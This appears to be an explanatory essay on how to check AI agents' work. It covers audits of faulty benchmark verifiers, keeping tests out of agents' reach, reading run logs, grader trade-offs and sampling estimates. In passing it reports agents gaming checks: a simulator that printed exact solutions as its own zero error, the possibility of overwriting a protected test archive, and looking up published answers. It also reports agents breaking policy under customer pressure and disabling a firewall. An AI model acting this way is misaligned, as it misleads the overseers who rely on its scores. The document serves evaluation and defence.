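The code's error rate was about ten times higher on real attempts than on the known cases. The known cases were also biased in its favour, because the researchers had kept only demonstrations that passed the task's verifier. Agents fail in ways that nobody thinks to include in the known cases, so a team should add each false verdict it discovers to them.

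### Two audits of faulty verifiers

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 faults they found in their own benchmark's verifiers and related materials. The benchmark has ten tasks in which agents make old scientific software run again, and thirteen in which agents build an engineering or business program from a specification. Of the 28 faults, 24 caused correct work to fail and 2 let wrong work pass. The researchers had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

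Several of the false fails came from the benchmark's expected results:

- Some accuracy limits were too strict. The researchers solved every case by the method that the specification prescribed and measured the error. The prescribed methods did not meet four of the limits.
- One reference answer for a foreign-currency calculation used a scale factor that the specification never defined. The researchers noticed because three models independently gave identical figures that contradicted it.
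- One reference program had a timing mistake. It had generated the expected answers itself, so it always agreed with them. Liu and colleagues now work out some answers by hand.

When several agents agree on an answer that differs from the reference, somebody should investigate, but the agents aren't necessarily right. In another case, four agents agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was correct. The program that generated the reference had repaired the shape's crossing edges before measuring its area, while the grading program had not.

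One of the two false passes came from a rule that a program must succeed on at least 90% of its cases. With 13 circuit designs, the rule allowed one failure, even though the verifier had proved that circuit wrong.

The other false pass was in a task to write a fluid flow simulator. One submission, only 134 lines long, simulated nothing. It evaluated the exact solutions printed in the specification and reported its own error as zero. After the researchers corrected the name of one output, it passed every check, because the verifier used the reported error instead of calculating it. An empty workspace had correctly failed this task, so testing that case alone did not reveal the flaw. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that passing showed the agents had written real solvers.

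The *Veritas* researchers audited other people's verifiers and mostly found the opposite error. For Agents' Last Exam, one language model read each verifier's code and listed suspected faults, and a second tried to refute them. Of 723 suspected faults, 158 survived. The researchers then tested 70 of these by running counterexamples against the real verifiers, confirming 36 and refuting 2. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't earn full marks in their set-up.

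Of the 158 surviving suspicions, 91 concerned verifiers that were too lenient and 29 concerned verifiers that were too strict. One verifier compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". On DeepSWE, the researchers removed one block of changes at a time from each reference solution. For 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still earned full marks.

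The two audits probably differ because of how the researchers searched. Researchers tend to notice when a capable agent unexpectedly fails, but a false pass looks like a success. Liu and colleagues were also still building their benchmark, whereas the published verifiers had already been partly corrected. The ratio of 24 to 2 is therefore poor evidence that false passes are rare, since finding them requires deliberately testing the verifier with wrong solutions.

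Verifiers written by agents tend to be too strict, so asking an agent to write one doesn't solve the problem. On Terminal-Bench, verifiers from the *Veritas* system rejected 97% of empty runs but accepted only 45% of reference solutions. The system's instructions helped on τ²-bench, where removing them lowered chance-corrected agreement with the official verdicts from 0.79 to 0.25. The τ²-bench instructions include judging results rather than methods and making each comparison as loose as possible while still rejecting wrong work.

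### Keep the check out of the worker's reach

SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password. This would let it replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. It is safer to copy the finished work to a fresh machine, run the tests there and store the results where the agent can't write.

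A team can let the agent use one set of tests and reserve another for the final verdict, so that an honest agent still gets feedback from tests.

Independence also depends on where the reviewer starts. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), which compares 17 ways of checking agents' work, distinguishes reviews guided by the agent's claims from reviews that begin with the task. A reviewer who begins with the task is more likely to notice a second backup server that the agent's report leaves out.

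### Read the record as well as the score

A score doesn't show how an agent reached its result. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts by agents on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then had a language model search records of the runs for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of what it flagged. They found problems that affect scores in both directions:

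- In eight cases on a web-research benchmark, agents found the published answers online instead of doing the research.
- In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of these agents might have failed anyway.
- One ready-made agent for τ-bench came with examples taken from the benchmark itself. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

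Records also show differences between failures that get the same score. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or publishes a user's credit card number.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used agents' logs to audit all 50 τ-bench airline tasks. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then judged each attempt without access to its score, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found errors in 25 tasks: nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or grading.

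Without those tasks, agents solved an average of 40.0% of the benchmark in all five attempts, up from 20.8%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' ability by about half. But the two averages imply that agents solved only 1.6% of the discarded tasks this reliably, and removing half of a test nearly doubles the score if almost no agent passes that half. The audit is good evidence that the tasks were faulty, but it doesn't show how agents would do on corrected versions.

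In 13 of the remaining tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. According to the records, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make log reading unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. They also argue that the result isn't all that matters, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. The second argument is persuasive for evaluations. For a single finished piece of work, the result usually matters most, but the log can still show side effects that nobody thought to check. For example, an agent may have turned off a firewall to make a backup that restores perfectly.

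A model reading a long record can also be wrong, and reading costs money. Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what to look for, comparing the model's labels with human ones on records not used to develop the instructions, and checking whether the behaviour occurs mainly in passed or failed runs. Shortcuts that appear only in failed runs, for instance, don't inflate a score.

### Fixed tests, model graders and human reviewers

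*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that each kind of verifier lacks one important quality. Tests are easy to repeat and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what people want. Model graders cover more but are easier to fool. Expert reviewers have good coverage and are hard to fool, but they can't review everything. The table also lists the typical errors of each kind of verifier.

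| | Fixed tests | Model grader | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High to write, low to run | Moderate, and higher for long records | High for every verdict |
| Repeatability | Usually identical, apart from flaky tests | Can change on identical input | Reviewers disagree on some cases |
| Typical false pass | A fault in a situation that no test covers | Work that looks or sounds finished | A fault that appears only when the program runs |
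| Typical false fail | Correct work in an unexpected form | A correct answer in different words | Sound work that the reviewer would have done differently |

Human verdicts are an imperfect standard, since maintainers sometimes reject patches that their own projects once merged. In Pham-Dinh and colleagues' audit, agreement corrected for chance was 0.86 between two people, 0.84 between the model grader and people, and 0.77 between the code and people.

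People also judge better with suitable evidence. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests don't always make an agent's work easier to check and suggests visual previews, especially for users who can't read the code. For a change to user permissions, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests running a test for each kind of user and each forbidden action.

Combining verifiers works best when each does what it is good at. The MCP-Atlas model grader was instructed to accept numbers within 5% of the right answer. In the *Veritas* audit, it rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 of 500 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40. One line of code would make that comparison correctly every time, and the model could be left to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

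A model can also look for evidence that a program then checks. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called Arbiter to judge solutions to programming problems. When Arbiter suspects a mistake, it must supply an input that makes the solution fail. A separate judge checks that the input is allowed and that the solution fails on it. This protects correct solutions from invented objections. Arbiter may find no such input for a wrong solution, so its approvals remain estimates.

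Arbiter's training also shows why the evidence matters. About 85% of the training solutions were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, the model almost stopped running tests, and its accuracy on other problems stayed below 60%. They then gave most of the reward for a working counterexample, and accuracy on a new set of problems reached 87%, up from 71% before training.

### Estimate the true success rate from a sample

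Even a carefully tested check will give some wrong verdicts, and a random sample can show roughly how many. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 runs pass. A reviewer examines 100 random passes and finds that 20 are wrong, then examines 100 random failures and finds that 5 are right. If *p* is the share of runs that pass, *a* the share of passes that are wrong and *b* the share of failures that are right, then

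true success rate = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b* = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50%

The check reported 60%. With samples of this size, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The reviewer should not know the check's verdicts, because they could influence the review.

The correction applies only to the total. About 120 of the 600 passes are wrong, but the reviewer has identified only 20 of them. If the company intends to use all 600, it still needs a better check.

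A check may give false passes even if a reviewer finds none in a sample. If the true share of false passes is *q*, a sample of *n* passes contains no false ones with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *n* = 60 and *q* = 5%, this probability is about 5%, so 60 clean passes rule out a false share above roughly 5% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this upper limit, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean passes.

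When two graders have judged the same runs, a reviewer can learn more by sampling their disagreements heavily. Pham-Dinh and colleagues' graders disagreed on 6.9% of task results, so a simple random sample of 120 would have contained only about eight disagreements. The researchers instead sampled each combination of verdicts separately, then weighted the results by how common each combination was. Without the weighting, the graders would have looked less accurate than they were.

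A random sample of runs can easily miss a rare disaster, such as one run in a thousand that deletes a database. It is better to search the records of all runs for deletion commands and have a person look at every match.

### Match the effort to the harm

A further check is worth its cost if the expected harm it prevents is greater. Suppose that 5% of passes are wrong and that a further check catches 80% of these for $20 of somebody's time per pass. It prevents a false pass once in 25 uses, so it pays for itself if a false pass does more than $500 of harm. (This ignores the cost of any correct work that it rejects.)

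Stricter checks usually reject more correct work. Deng and colleagues tried a training penalty for approving wrong solutions. Going by their percentages on 630 hard examples, false passes fell from 46 to 31 while false fails rose from 49 to 78. Accepting 29 more false fails to prevent 15 false passes is worthwhile only if a false pass does at least about twice as much harm as a false fail. They left the penalty out of their final model.

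The other consideration is how easily somebody can undo the mistake.

| Work | If a false pass gets through | A reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| A script that draws one chart | The user corrects it and runs it again | Look at the chart |
| A change to a shop's product page | Some customers see a faulty page until the team restores the old one | Automatic tests and a staged release |
| The nightly backup | The business may lose its records | Regular trial restores, run by somebody other than the script's author |
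| A large payment or a permanent deletion | Nobody may be able to reverse it | Independent checks and a person's approval beforehand |

For work in the last two rows, "unable to determine" should count as a failure until somebody resolves it. For the chart, the user can look again.

Whether people can undo a mistake also depends on when they notice it. A bad backup is easy to replace the next morning, while the original database still exists. If a company tests a restore only once a year, it could rely on bad backups for up to twelve months, and if the database's disk fails in that time, nobody can make a good backup from it.
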